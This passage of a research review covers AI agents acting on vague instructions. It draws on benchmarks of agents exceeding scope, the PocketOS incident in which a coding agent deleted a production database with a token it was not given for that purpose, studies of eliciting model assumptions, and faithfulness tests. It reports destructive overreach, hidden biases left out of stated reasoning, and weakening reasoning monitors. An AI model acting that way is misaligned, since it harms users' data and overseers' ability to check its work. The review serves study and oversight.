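| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, of runs that acted | Asked a question |
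|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 |

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the first range as a share of all runs. DeepSeek-V4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations because it nearly always acted, so it would rank first on a leaderboard that counted only successes.

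The next table shows how the results changed along each axis, from the clearest or safest level to the vaguest or most dangerous. It pools all five configurations, with extra weight on DeepSeek-V4. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| Axis | Acted (%) | Safe success (%) | Wrong object (%) | Exceeded scope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
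| Target | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Blast radius | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

Vague targets caused by far the most damage. Much of the 75.1% error rate is unavoidable once an agent acts, since a guess among four equally plausible objects is wrong 75% of the time. The better evidence of a problem is that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was vaguest. Multiplying the two columns shows that the share of all runs that changed a wrong object rose from about 7% to about 45%.

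Agents also exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs where they acted on a clearly named target, so vague targets can't explain these cases. Some of those requests were vague about the action, though, and Ji and colleagues accept that the minimum necessary scope is debatable for a few tasks.

### High stakes barely changed what agents did

An agent should be surer of a guess before acting on it when a mistake would do more damage, yet raising the blast radius lowered the rate of action by only 1.5 percentage points. The largest drop for any configuration was five points, for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode. Explicit refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

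Some of this is reasonable, because a clear instruction to delete a named branch is still clear when the project is shared. But only one of the 16 combinations of intent and target is fully explicit. If agents had become more cautious about the other 15 when the stakes were high, the average should have changed more.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. A task's danger doesn't make a missing fact visible in the same way. The pattern was less regular for vagueness about intent. In Claude Code, Haiku asked questions in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest.

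How often agents exceeded the scope also varied with the kind of system. In seven of the nine groups of tasks, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%. It was 59.8% for tasks that deploy programs or direct traffic to them, and 77.2% for tasks that manage capacity, settings and monitoring. These tasks often run through shared controls. For instance, an agent trying to silence one known alert might edit a rule that also governs other alerts. The 77.2% figure is less certain than it looks, because the paper lists seven families in that group in one place and three in another.

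These figures don't estimate how often agents cause real incidents. Ji and colleagues switched off approval requests. Users who read those requests, rather than approving them out of habit, would have stopped some of the mistakes. The agents used real tools for files and code branches, but simulated versions of services too large to run in the test environment, such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. A real workplace also contains clues about which object someone means. Two of the three models were small, and much stronger models have since overtaken them.

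### Goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (October 2026) covers newer models and a wider range of work, including sales reports, meeting schedules and broken software. It has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models (two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, plus GLM-5.3) ran every version of every task three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

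In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, it contains only the file's location. In a sales task, the complete request identifies the authoritative data source, while the ambiguous one mentions only "available task sources".

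Compliance covers every constraint in the complete version, including any that the request left out. The first four columns of figures are percentages of runs. The last two show the estimated change, in percentage points, if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Information | Completion | Compliance | Both | Asked a question | Completion, estimated change | Compliance, estimated change |
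|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | +6.6 | +0.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | +24.2 | +0.3 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | +6.4 | +0.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | +9.6 | +0.7 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | +1.3 | +4.7 |

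Agents sometimes leave a task unfinished without asking for clarification. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness with missing goals, 112 of 141 runs broke no rules but left the work unfinished. The agent had asked for clarification in 55 of those 112 runs.

The altered requests sometimes invited the violation, so the constraint results need careful interpretation. The complete version of a scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and one tool's description warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet was therefore following the request as written. The 4.7% compliance rate shows how much agents depended on the explicit ban, but is only weak evidence that they were reckless. The ambiguous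 version is a somewhat fairer test because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material. Agents still broke the constraints in more than half of those runs.

### What clarification could have recovered

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the gains in the table are estimates. Whenever an agent asked something, the researchers replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model, harness and task when the request was complete. They left the other runs unchanged. In symbols,

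estimated result = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is the observed result, and F is the average of the three matching runs with complete information.

Averaged over cases where information was ambiguous and cases where it was missing, completion rose by 15.4 percentage points when the information concerned goals and by 8.0 points when it concerned context. When it concerned constraints, completion rose by only 1.2 points and compliance by only 4.5 points, to 30.1%.

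The gain for constraints is small mainly because agents rarely asked. With missing goals, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and in those runs the replacement raised the rate of complete and compliant runs by 75.5 points. This amounts to about 24 points over all runs (0.318 × 75.5). With missing constraints, the gain in runs where agents asked was almost as large, at 64.8 points, but they asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the overall gain was about 3 points. If they had asked in every run, the same method would have raised the rate to 76.5%, the same as for complete requests.

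These estimates assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They also ignore any damage done before the agent asked. An agent that opened a forbidden file and then asked whether it was allowed to would count as compliant if its matching runs were compliant. The estimates therefore make late questions look better than they are, which matters most when an action can't be undone.

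The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but 3.0% in OpenClaw. UnderSpecBench shows a similar gap for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a developer could make an agent ask more without retraining the model. But the effect on success rates is hard to predict. In *AM-Bench*, moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the larger DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

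### The PocketOS deletion

An incident at PocketOS shows how an assumption about scope might cause damage outside a benchmark. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which was stored with the hosting company Railway.

PocketOS and its host, Railway, agree on the main facts. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent sent a delete request with a valid access token that covered the customer's entire account. Railway's system deleted the data at once and offered no way to undo it. In a post of 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, announced that the data had been recovered. Railway confirmed the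 recovery by email for Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Most of what is known about the agent's behaviour comes from Crane's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published before Railway recovered the data. He reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. The deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database describes the agent as "reportedly" running that model. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

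The two companies' accounts differ on some details. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, and that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's process didn't make that option obvious, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway also kept separate disaster-recovery copies elsewhere. Crane's customers still spent a Saturday without records of three months of bookings, including those of people who arrived to collect cars.

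The agent's explanation made the incident famous, but it is the least certain part of the story. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If that is true, the agent acted on a silent default assumption and disclosed it only afterwards. But a model can write a plausible reason for its action whether or not that reason influenced what it did. Futurism calls Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

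The delete command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether the volume belonged to staging or production. An overseer who approved commands one at a time would have had to look up the identifier to find the mistaken guess.

Ji and colleagues cite the incident as an example of an underspecified instruction, but it only partly fits. Their benchmark gives agents vaguely worded jobs, whereas by both companies' accounts, nobody had asked this agent to delete anything. Clearer wording might not have prevented the deletion, because few people would think to add "and don't delete the production database" to a request about a test system. Crane's project also had rules against guessing, and the agent's instructions forbade destructive version-control commands that the user hadn't requested.

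Such incidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"), describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them. The company's main remedy was to extend that delay to requests from programs, which helps even if the agent's guesses don't improve. A wrong deletion can still be reversed during those 48 hours, so a report after the fact is useful again. The delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, but Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes.

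## Getting a model to list its assumptions

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database explained its guess only after Crane asked. Models seldom volunteer the assumptions behind ordinary data analysis either, even when the analysis is otherwise sound. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk in three settings:

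- In child welfare, the code predicts whether someone will report a child to a hotline again within six months, to help staff choose which calls to investigate.
- In healthcare, it predicts patients' costs, to help decide who joins a care programme.
- In employment, it predicts earnings, to help decide who gets job training.

In all three, past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose high-risk children have a 50% chance of a second report if nobody helps the family and a 15% chance if someone does, while for low-risk children the chances are 20% and 10%. The agency investigated and helped 90% of the high-risk children and 10% of the low-risk ones. Its records will show a second report for 18.5% of high-risk children and 19% of low-risk children. Code trained on all the records would rank the high-risk children as slightly safer.

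One remedy is to train only on children whom the agency did not investigate. This gives the right answer if two assumptions hold:

- **Conditional ignorability:** among children with the same recorded details, those the agency investigated would have had the same average risk without help as those it didn't. This fails if staff investigated because a caller sounded frightened and nobody recorded that.
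- **Overlap:** for every kind of child the code will score, the agency left some cases uninvestigated. This fails if it always investigated children who had previously been removed from home, because no record shows how such a child fares without an investigation.

One version of the prompt told the models to list their assumptions. Among responses with sound code, only 13 of 534 (2.4%) from the six models tested in August 2026 named any. The five newer models tested in September did so in 95 of 450 (21.1%). A response counted if it named just one assumption, so even these responses could be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses, but in only 3 of 30 healthcare responses and 7 of 30 employment responses.

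### When the prompt chooses the method

These low rates come from a prompt that already specified the method. The table shows how often the five newer models named an assumption under four of the study's seven prompts. It covers only responses whose code adjusted for past decisions.

| What the prompt supplied | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | 27 of 34 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 117 |
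| How past decisions may affect outcomes | 133 of 139 | 90 of 143 | 86 of 149 |
| The method | 54 of 150 | 17 of 150 | 24 of 150 |
| The method and conditional ignorability | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

The last row shows only that models repeat an assumption the prompt has given them. The second row is more informative, because when the prompt explained the problem and left the method open, the newer models named an assumption in 72% of responses. A model given an exact method may leave the justification to whoever chose that method, though the study didn't test this explanation. If it is right, an analyst who gives precise instructions could get fewer warnings than one who describes the problem.

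Letting a model choose the method isn't enough to make it name its assumptions. When the employment prompt gave only the task and the data, the newer models found a sound method in 117 of 150 responses but named an assumption in seven. The rate of naming an assumption also varies widely between models from the same company. When the prompt explained the effect of past decisions, GPT-6 Astra named an assumption in 28 of 30 responses and GPT-6 Sol in 2 of 30.

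The newer models more often disclosed problems they hadn't fixed. When given only the child welfare task and the data, they acknowledged in 86 of 150 responses that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but wrote code that didn't correct for this. Of these responses, 63 warned that the code did not predict what would happen without an investigation. An analyst who reads that warning can ask for a different method.

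### From a login system to a list of choices

A developer can also ask for the assumptions directly. Wu's AssumptionMiner does this for code, and the main example is a login system that "checks credentials and returns a session token" (a code that keeps the user logged in). It works in five steps:

1. A model writes the program. In the example, it takes fewer than a dozen lines and protects stored passwords with MD5.
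2. A second prompt gives a model the request and the finished code. It asks for every design decision that the request did not require, with at least one realistic alternative to each.
3. The same prompt tells the model to put each decision into a structured record. The record has a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity rating.
4. A separate program links each record to lines of code. It searches suitable parts of the code for words from the record, then narrows the match to the smallest relevant region.
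5. The developer sees the records as cards beside the code and can accept, reject or edit each one. If she changes MD5 to bcrypt, a deliberately slow method designed for passwords, a model rewrites only the linked lines.

The login system contains four other assumptions. Session tokens never expire. Three failed attempts raise an error with no structured message. Sessions exist only in memory, so restarting the program logs everyone out. The code searches records one at a time, so searches slow down as the number of records grows.

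According to Wu's introduction, the model produces the code and the list together, but the paper's procedure extracts the list from finished code. Overseers can therefore check the description in each record against the code. The reason in the record is harder to trust because the model writes it after the code. A later section covers tests of whether such reports are faithful.

### Six categories of assumption

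Wu developed six categories of assumptions by examining 30 generated programs, then built a benchmark of 180 short Python tasks. The benchmark contains 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task, in programs of about 11 lines. HumanEval and MBPP, two established sets of programming problems, supplied 150 of the tasks, and the other 30 are new.

The table shows how common each category is and how well two open-weight models identified it. For the F1 scores, a reported assumption counts as correct if it belongs to the right category.

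| Category | Example | Tasks containing it (%) | F1, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | F1, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The input list is never empty | 86 | 0.709 | 0.799 |
| Error policy | Return an empty list if there is no answer | 81 | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| Performance | Use more memory to save time | 76 | 0.851 | 0.781 |
| Data format | Return positions, not numbers | 75 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
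| Persistence | Keep sessions in memory | 4 | 0.667 | 0.588 |
| Security | Protect passwords with MD5 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.533 |

Both models did worst on persistence and security, where a wrong assumption can lose data or expose passwords. These scores are rough because the benchmark contains only eight persistence assumptions and five security ones, all in the 30 new tasks. On security, Qwen matched three of the five and reported four that did not match. If one of those four had matched, its F1 score would have been 0.667 instead of 0.500.

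One model missed that a program kept its user records only in memory, because the line that created the empty table contained no word related to storage. In another case, a model reported that login tokens expired after an hour, although the code contained no expiry rule. That error may be worse than an omission, because the developer could believe the code has a protection that it lacks.

The categories describe choices that appear in code, so they would fit the risk-prediction study poorly. Code that trains only on uninvestigated cases shows which records it uses, but not whether agency staff relied on information they never recorded.

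### Which prompt finds the most assumptions

Wu compared four prompts in a preliminary experiment on the 30 new tasks.

| Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| List the questions you would ask before coding | 0.37 |
| List your assumptions | 0.41 |
| Reason first, then list your assumptions | 0.56 |
| Two-phase prompt (steps 2 and 3 above) | 0.59 |

Asking the model to reason first produced most of the improvement. The remaining gap of 0.03 amounts to about three assumptions if the lists were of similar length, which is too few to establish that the two-phase prompt is better. Questions scored low partly because of how the test was designed. A question such as "Should the function accept negative numbers?" may be worth asking, but it doesn't identify what the code does with them.

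The test also favoured the two-phase prompt, because GPT-4o had used that same prompt to write the reference lists. A model given this prompt is more likely to divide up decisions as the lists do and to use the same six categories.

Reasoning also helped in a second comparison, reported in *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026). HiddenLens looks for assumptions in software requirements, which are written descriptions of what a system must do. Given a requirement that a system process requests "quickly", it identifies the vague word, offers options such as "within 200 milliseconds", and rewrites the requirement once a person has chosen one.

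Llama 3.3 70B achieved an F1 score of 0.65 with no examples in the prompt, 0.72 with three examples, and 0.79 when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. A simple search for vague words scored 0.46.

Part of this improvement may come from wording, because the test counted an assumption as correct if it shared enough text with a reference entry. Examples could therefore raise the score by teaching the model how to phrase its answers. The source of the reference entries is also unclear. Singh and colleagues say that the annotation was manual, but they describe sending each requirement to a language model and storing the assumptions it returns.

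The format of a question can also change what a model reports about its own work. In 1,260 conversations, Zhang and Coston asked six models how confident they were that their choice of training records avoided the distortion from past decisions. One version of the question asked for a percentage, and another offered categories such as "somewhat confident". Both let the model answer that its code didn't attempt to avoid the distortion. In 331 conversations, the model gave that answer when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category in the other version. Both questions were about the same code, though their wording also differed slightly.

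### The right category and the actual decision

Wu's best result that doesn't rely on GPT-4o comes from an ensemble that combines the lists from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. It scored an F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.225 for a program that read only the comments in the code. As with the scores by category, an entry's category only had to match one in the reference list to count as correct.

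Matching assumptions by category can give a model credit for the wrong one. In the program that finds two numbers with a given sum, "there is exactly one valid pair" and "return an empty list if there is no pair" both count as error policy. A model that reported only the first would get credit even if the reference list contained only the second.

A stricter measure also requires the two descriptions to have similar meanings, as judged by a program that compares sentences. On this measure, the ensemble's F1 fell to 0.662, meaning it identified about 450 of the 676 assumptions, so a developer who relied on its list would miss roughly one in three. The stricter score is approximate, because the program's judgments matched human ones on only 24 of the 30 pairs used to calibrate it.

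Qwen and DeepSeek scored nearly the same on categories, the easier measure (0.774 and 0.771), but Qwen scored higher on actual decisions (0.654 versus 0.565).

The ensemble also keeps at most one entry per category for each program, so it could never report both of the error-policy assumptions above. The category frequencies imply that about 13% of the reference assumptions share a category with an earlier entry in the same task's list, so the ensemble could find at most about 87% of the assumptions even if both models were perfect.

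### Changing one assumption

AssumptionMiner is also meant to make a wrong assumption easy to change. To test this, Wu had GPT-4o replace the most severe assumption in each of the 180 programs with its first listed alternative. The table compares four ways of making the change. An edit size of 0 means none of the code changed, and 1 means all of it did.

| Method | Edit size | Programs with valid syntax (%) | Seconds |
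|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the linked lines | 0.244 | 83.3 | 2.40 |
| Give the model the whole program to edit | 0.306 | 100 | 1.46 |
| Regenerate the program with the revised assumption | 0.549 | 100 | 1.61 |
| Write a new prompt | 0.574 | 100 | 1.79 |

Rewriting only the linked lines produced the smallest edits but left about 30 programs that would not run. Most of these failed because a change in one place broke code elsewhere. In the login system, for example, switching to bcrypt can break the separate code that handles a wrong password.

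The experiment didn't check whether the revised programs did what the revision asked. A method that left the code unchanged would have had an edit size of 0 and perfect syntax. On this evidence, editing the whole program looks like the better choice, because the edits were only about a quarter larger and every program remained valid. The developer could still use the list to see what to change.

The links from assumptions to code were often inaccurate. For 109 assumptions that people had checked, the default method highlighted roughly the right lines 56.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a plain keyword search and 64.2% when Qwen was used to find the lines. A developer who reads only the highlighted lines could therefore approve an assumption without seeing the code that implements it.

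### How reliable the reference lists are

GPT-4o wrote the reference list for every task, so its own F1 of 0.884 partly measures its agreement with itself. The open-weight models' scores also measure agreement with GPT-4o. If one of them found a real assumption that GPT-4o had missed, the benchmark would count that assumption as an error.

Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the lists for the 30 new tasks. They agreed that 110 of the 111 entries were valid assumptions, and removed two after discussion. This is good evidence that the entries are valid but not that the lists are complete, because the developers judged the entries GPT-4o had proposed and did not compile their own lists. Nobody checked the lists for the other 150 tasks.

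The models tested all date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The tasks are also much smaller than real software projects. Wu didn't test whether developers make better decisions with the list, and a later section covers studies of that question.

### Newer models and tests that run the code

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, without using a model to grade the answers. Each of the 40 tasks contains one hidden decision and comes with two programs written to differ only in that decision. One task is to compute the volume of a sphere, but it doesn't specify how to handle a negative radius. For a radius of −2, one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. Both programs give the same answer for a radius of 3.5, so testing that value doesn't show which decision a program made.

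A model first lists the points that the request leaves open and suggests a test input for each. With this step alone, one model produced an input on which the two programs gave different results in 31 of 40 tasks, and the other model did so in 36. In an extra step, the model writes two throwaway programs that differ on the listed point, and keeps the input only if they give different results on it. With this step, both models reached 37 tasks (92.5%).

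The extra step corrects a common mistake, which is suggesting a test that gives the same result under either assumption. For example, a user may not have said whether a function may reorder their list while finding its smallest number. A model may suggest testing this with the list 3, 1, 2, but the function returns 1 whether or not it reorders the list. A useful test must check the list afterwards.

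The lists with high coverage were long. Only 37% to 40% of the points that remained after the extra step concerned the hidden decision. The others were not necessarily wrong, since a short request can leave many things open, but someone still has to read them. In the 40 tasks, 34 of one model's inputs and 36 of the other's were usable and separated the programs because of the intended decision. One of the failed inputs instead exposed a bug in a reference program.

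Mitsui also compared reviews of finished code with reviews of the original request. When a model was given the request, the tests and the code and asked where the code might differ from what the user wanted, it named the hidden decision in 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the request instead, it named the decision in all 30 reviews, which listed a median of seven points each.

This seems to conflict with AssumptionMiner, which finds many assumptions by reading finished code. The results may differ because AssumptionMiner asks for every decision that the request did not require, whereas Mitsui's prompt asks for possible departures from the user's intent, and a sensible default may not look like a departure. Nobody has tried both questions on the same tasks.

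The two approaches could also complement each other. A list made from the request can include a decision that is easy to overlook in the code, but it doesn't show which option the code uses. Running the code on the test input usually does. If the sphere program returns −33.51 for a radius of −2, it accepts negative values. The user can then choose the result she wants, and Mitsui's system saves that choice as a test for later versions. Ordinary tests often can't show which option the code uses, since 42.7% of 600 model-written test suites had no test that distinguished the two.

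*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that also keeps a lasting record of decisions. The programmer and the agent work out the decisions together, and the assistant ties each one to a specification of how the code should behave. The record therefore describes what the programmer wants, whereas AssumptionMiner's list starts from what the model has already done.

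The completeness of a model's list is easier to measure when a program can detect the assumptions. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study that has not yet reported results, proposes this for external libraries, which are packages of other people's code. The study will find new libraries by parsing the code and installation commands, so it won't need a model to write the reference list. It will then measure what share of those libraries the agent names in its response, with and without an instruction to name every one. The researchers expect agents to omit some even with the instruction.

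## Checking that the listed assumptions are the ones the model used

A list of assumptions is incomplete if it leaves out one that affected the output, and unfaithful if it includes one that had no effect. A list can score high against a reference list, like those in the previous section, even if the model didn't rely on the assumptions it listed.

### Changing one fact

The direct way to check whether the model used a listed assumption is to change the assumed fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. Wu's definition already includes this test for code. For advice, an overseer can state the changed fact in the request.

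Suppose someone asks how long to roast a chicken, and a model answers "about 90 minutes, assuming a medium bird and a fan oven". We then repeat the question several times, adding one new fact each time. These invented results fill the four possible cells:

| | The answer changes | The answer stays at 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Size: 120 minutes for a large bird | Oven: still 90 minutes without a fan |
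| Not listed | Stuffing: 115 minutes for a stuffed bird | Feed: still 90 minutes for a corn-fed bird |

The entry about size is faithful. The entry about the oven looks sensible because a fan affects cooking time, but the model made no allowance for it, so a cook with a fan oven would wrongly believe that the 90 minutes took the fan into account. Leaving out the feed does no harm. Leaving out the stuffing is the most dangerous error, because a cook with a medium stuffed bird and a fan oven would find nothing wrong with the list and take the chicken out 25 minutes early.

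These results show that size matters, but not which size the model assumed. For that, we also need the answer to the original question. If A(x) is the answer to request x, a is the listed value and b is an alternative, the entry passes when

A(x) = A(x + a) and A(x + a) ≠ A(x + b)

If the model answered 75 minutes when told that the bird was medium, the original 90 minutes must have rested on something else.

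An answer that doesn't change is weaker evidence than one that does. If a model rejects a loan because of both a low income and a poor credit score, correcting either one alone may leave the rejection in place, although the model used both. A final answer can also hide a small effect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, therefore compares the probabilities of all the possible answers before and after an edit:

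shift = ½ × sum over answers of |probability before − probability after|

If the probability of approving a loan falls from 90% to 70%, the shift is 0.2, even though approval is still the more likely answer. The study removes an object from an image, measures the shift, and checks whether the model's explanations mention the object. In a manual audit of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 124 and the check for a mention was correct in 130, so both the editing and the checking sometimes fail.

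### Factors that sway decisions without being mentioned

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for three decisions: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as religion. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions.
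2. A model writes two versions of each application that are meant to differ only in that factor.
3. The tested model reasons in writing about each version and makes a decision.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a justification. The researchers drop any factor cited in more than 30% of these cases.
5. A statistical test checks whether the remaining factors push decisions in a consistent direction.

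The last step is needed because a model can give different answers to the same application by chance. If a factor has no effect, chance differences should favour each version about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the results depart from an even split.

Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, there are 70 in which the model approves only the version with the factor and 30 in which it approves only the version without it. In its simplest form, the test statistic is (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about six times in 100,000. The effect size is (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

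The researchers typically tested between 30 and 190 factors per model, so several would have passed an ordinary 5% threshold by chance. To correct for this, they divided the 5% by the number of factors, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 factors, the threshold would be 0.05%, which the example still passes.

The table shows in how many of the seven models each factor raised the chance of success without often being cited in the reasoning. A dash means the main results list no such effect.

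| Factor that helped the applicant | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being female | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority, or having a name that suggests it | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Writing in correct English | – | 3 | – |
| Writing in a formal tone | – | 2 | – |
| Belonging to a minority religion | – | 1 | – |
| Speaking Spanish | 1 | – | – |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the effect of ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions was one of the two largest. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, the model rejected the loan, citing an implausible income for the job and possible fraud. When it described the janitor as African American, the model approved the loan, citing the same income as a strength.

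Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where changing it had changed the decision. An overseer who read only the rejection would have found a reasonable explanation in it. Because the application stated the applicant's ethnicity, the silent assumption was whatever the model inferred from it, perhaps about whether the applicant was telling the truth.

Most factors that influenced decisions appeared in the reasoning. On the loan task, 99 factors had a significant effect on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the study counted 96 of them as mentioned. For an ordinary model built on the same base, the figure was 104 of 107, so reasoning training seems to have made little difference to disclosure. But the 30% threshold is low. A factor cited in 40% of the changed decisions counts as mentioned, although an overseer would not see it in the other 60%.

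### Errors in the edits and in the mention check

Changing exactly one thing about an application is hard. A filter removed 42% of the candidate factors because their edits seemed to change something else too, but some flawed edits remained. In the paper's example of tone, an applicant wants to borrow $73,937 for a holiday, and Gemma 3 27B approves only the formal version. That version also says the holiday is for the applicant's family, which the casual excerpt doesn't mention, so the family may have mattered more than the tone.

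About a third of the published confidence intervals include zero, even though every effect passed a much stricter test. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if the two versions had come from unrelated applicants, so they may have been calculated without accounting for the pairing.

Two annotators who had worked on the study independently labelled 100 samples to check the mention detector, GPT-5-mini. Their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.737, and the detector matched their combined judgment 84% of the time. It flagged mentions the annotators didn't find more often than it missed ones they did, so it probably caused the study to miss some hidden factors. Annotators from outside the study would provide a stronger check.

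Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the whole procedure on planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones.

A model can mention a factor that influenced its decision and still misstate the factor's effect. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Grok sometimes brought up an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The study counts these remarks as mentions, even though they are wrong if the background changed the decision.

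Disclosure also depends on the kind of bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines 163 medical models trained to have a known bias. When these models gave the biased answer, their reasoning used the bias 79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. A model that discloses one kind of assumption may therefore fail to disclose another.

### Editing the reasoning instead of the request

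Some tests edit a model's written reasoning without changing the request. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that supports a different conclusion. It counts the original reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning and answer are consistent with each other and the insertion changes the position stated in one of them.

According to *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), the results of such edits are ambiguous. If the answer changes, the model may only be following the edited text. If the answer stays the same, the original information may have reached the answer through the model's internal activity.

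The paper's stricter test swaps that internal activity. In the chicken example, we would run the model on a question about a large bird, record its activity at the words where it states the size, and copy that activity into the same place in a run about a medium bird. The size step passes only if the answer becomes 120 minutes, the answer for a large bird, because any other change could mean that the swap disrupted the model. Of the two models compared, the more capable one passed more consistently. The weaker model's reasoning had less to do with its answers as the tasks got harder.

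Checks based on reading the reasoning may become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models were limited to problems that would take them at most about 6 minutes.

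### Assumptions about what the user wants

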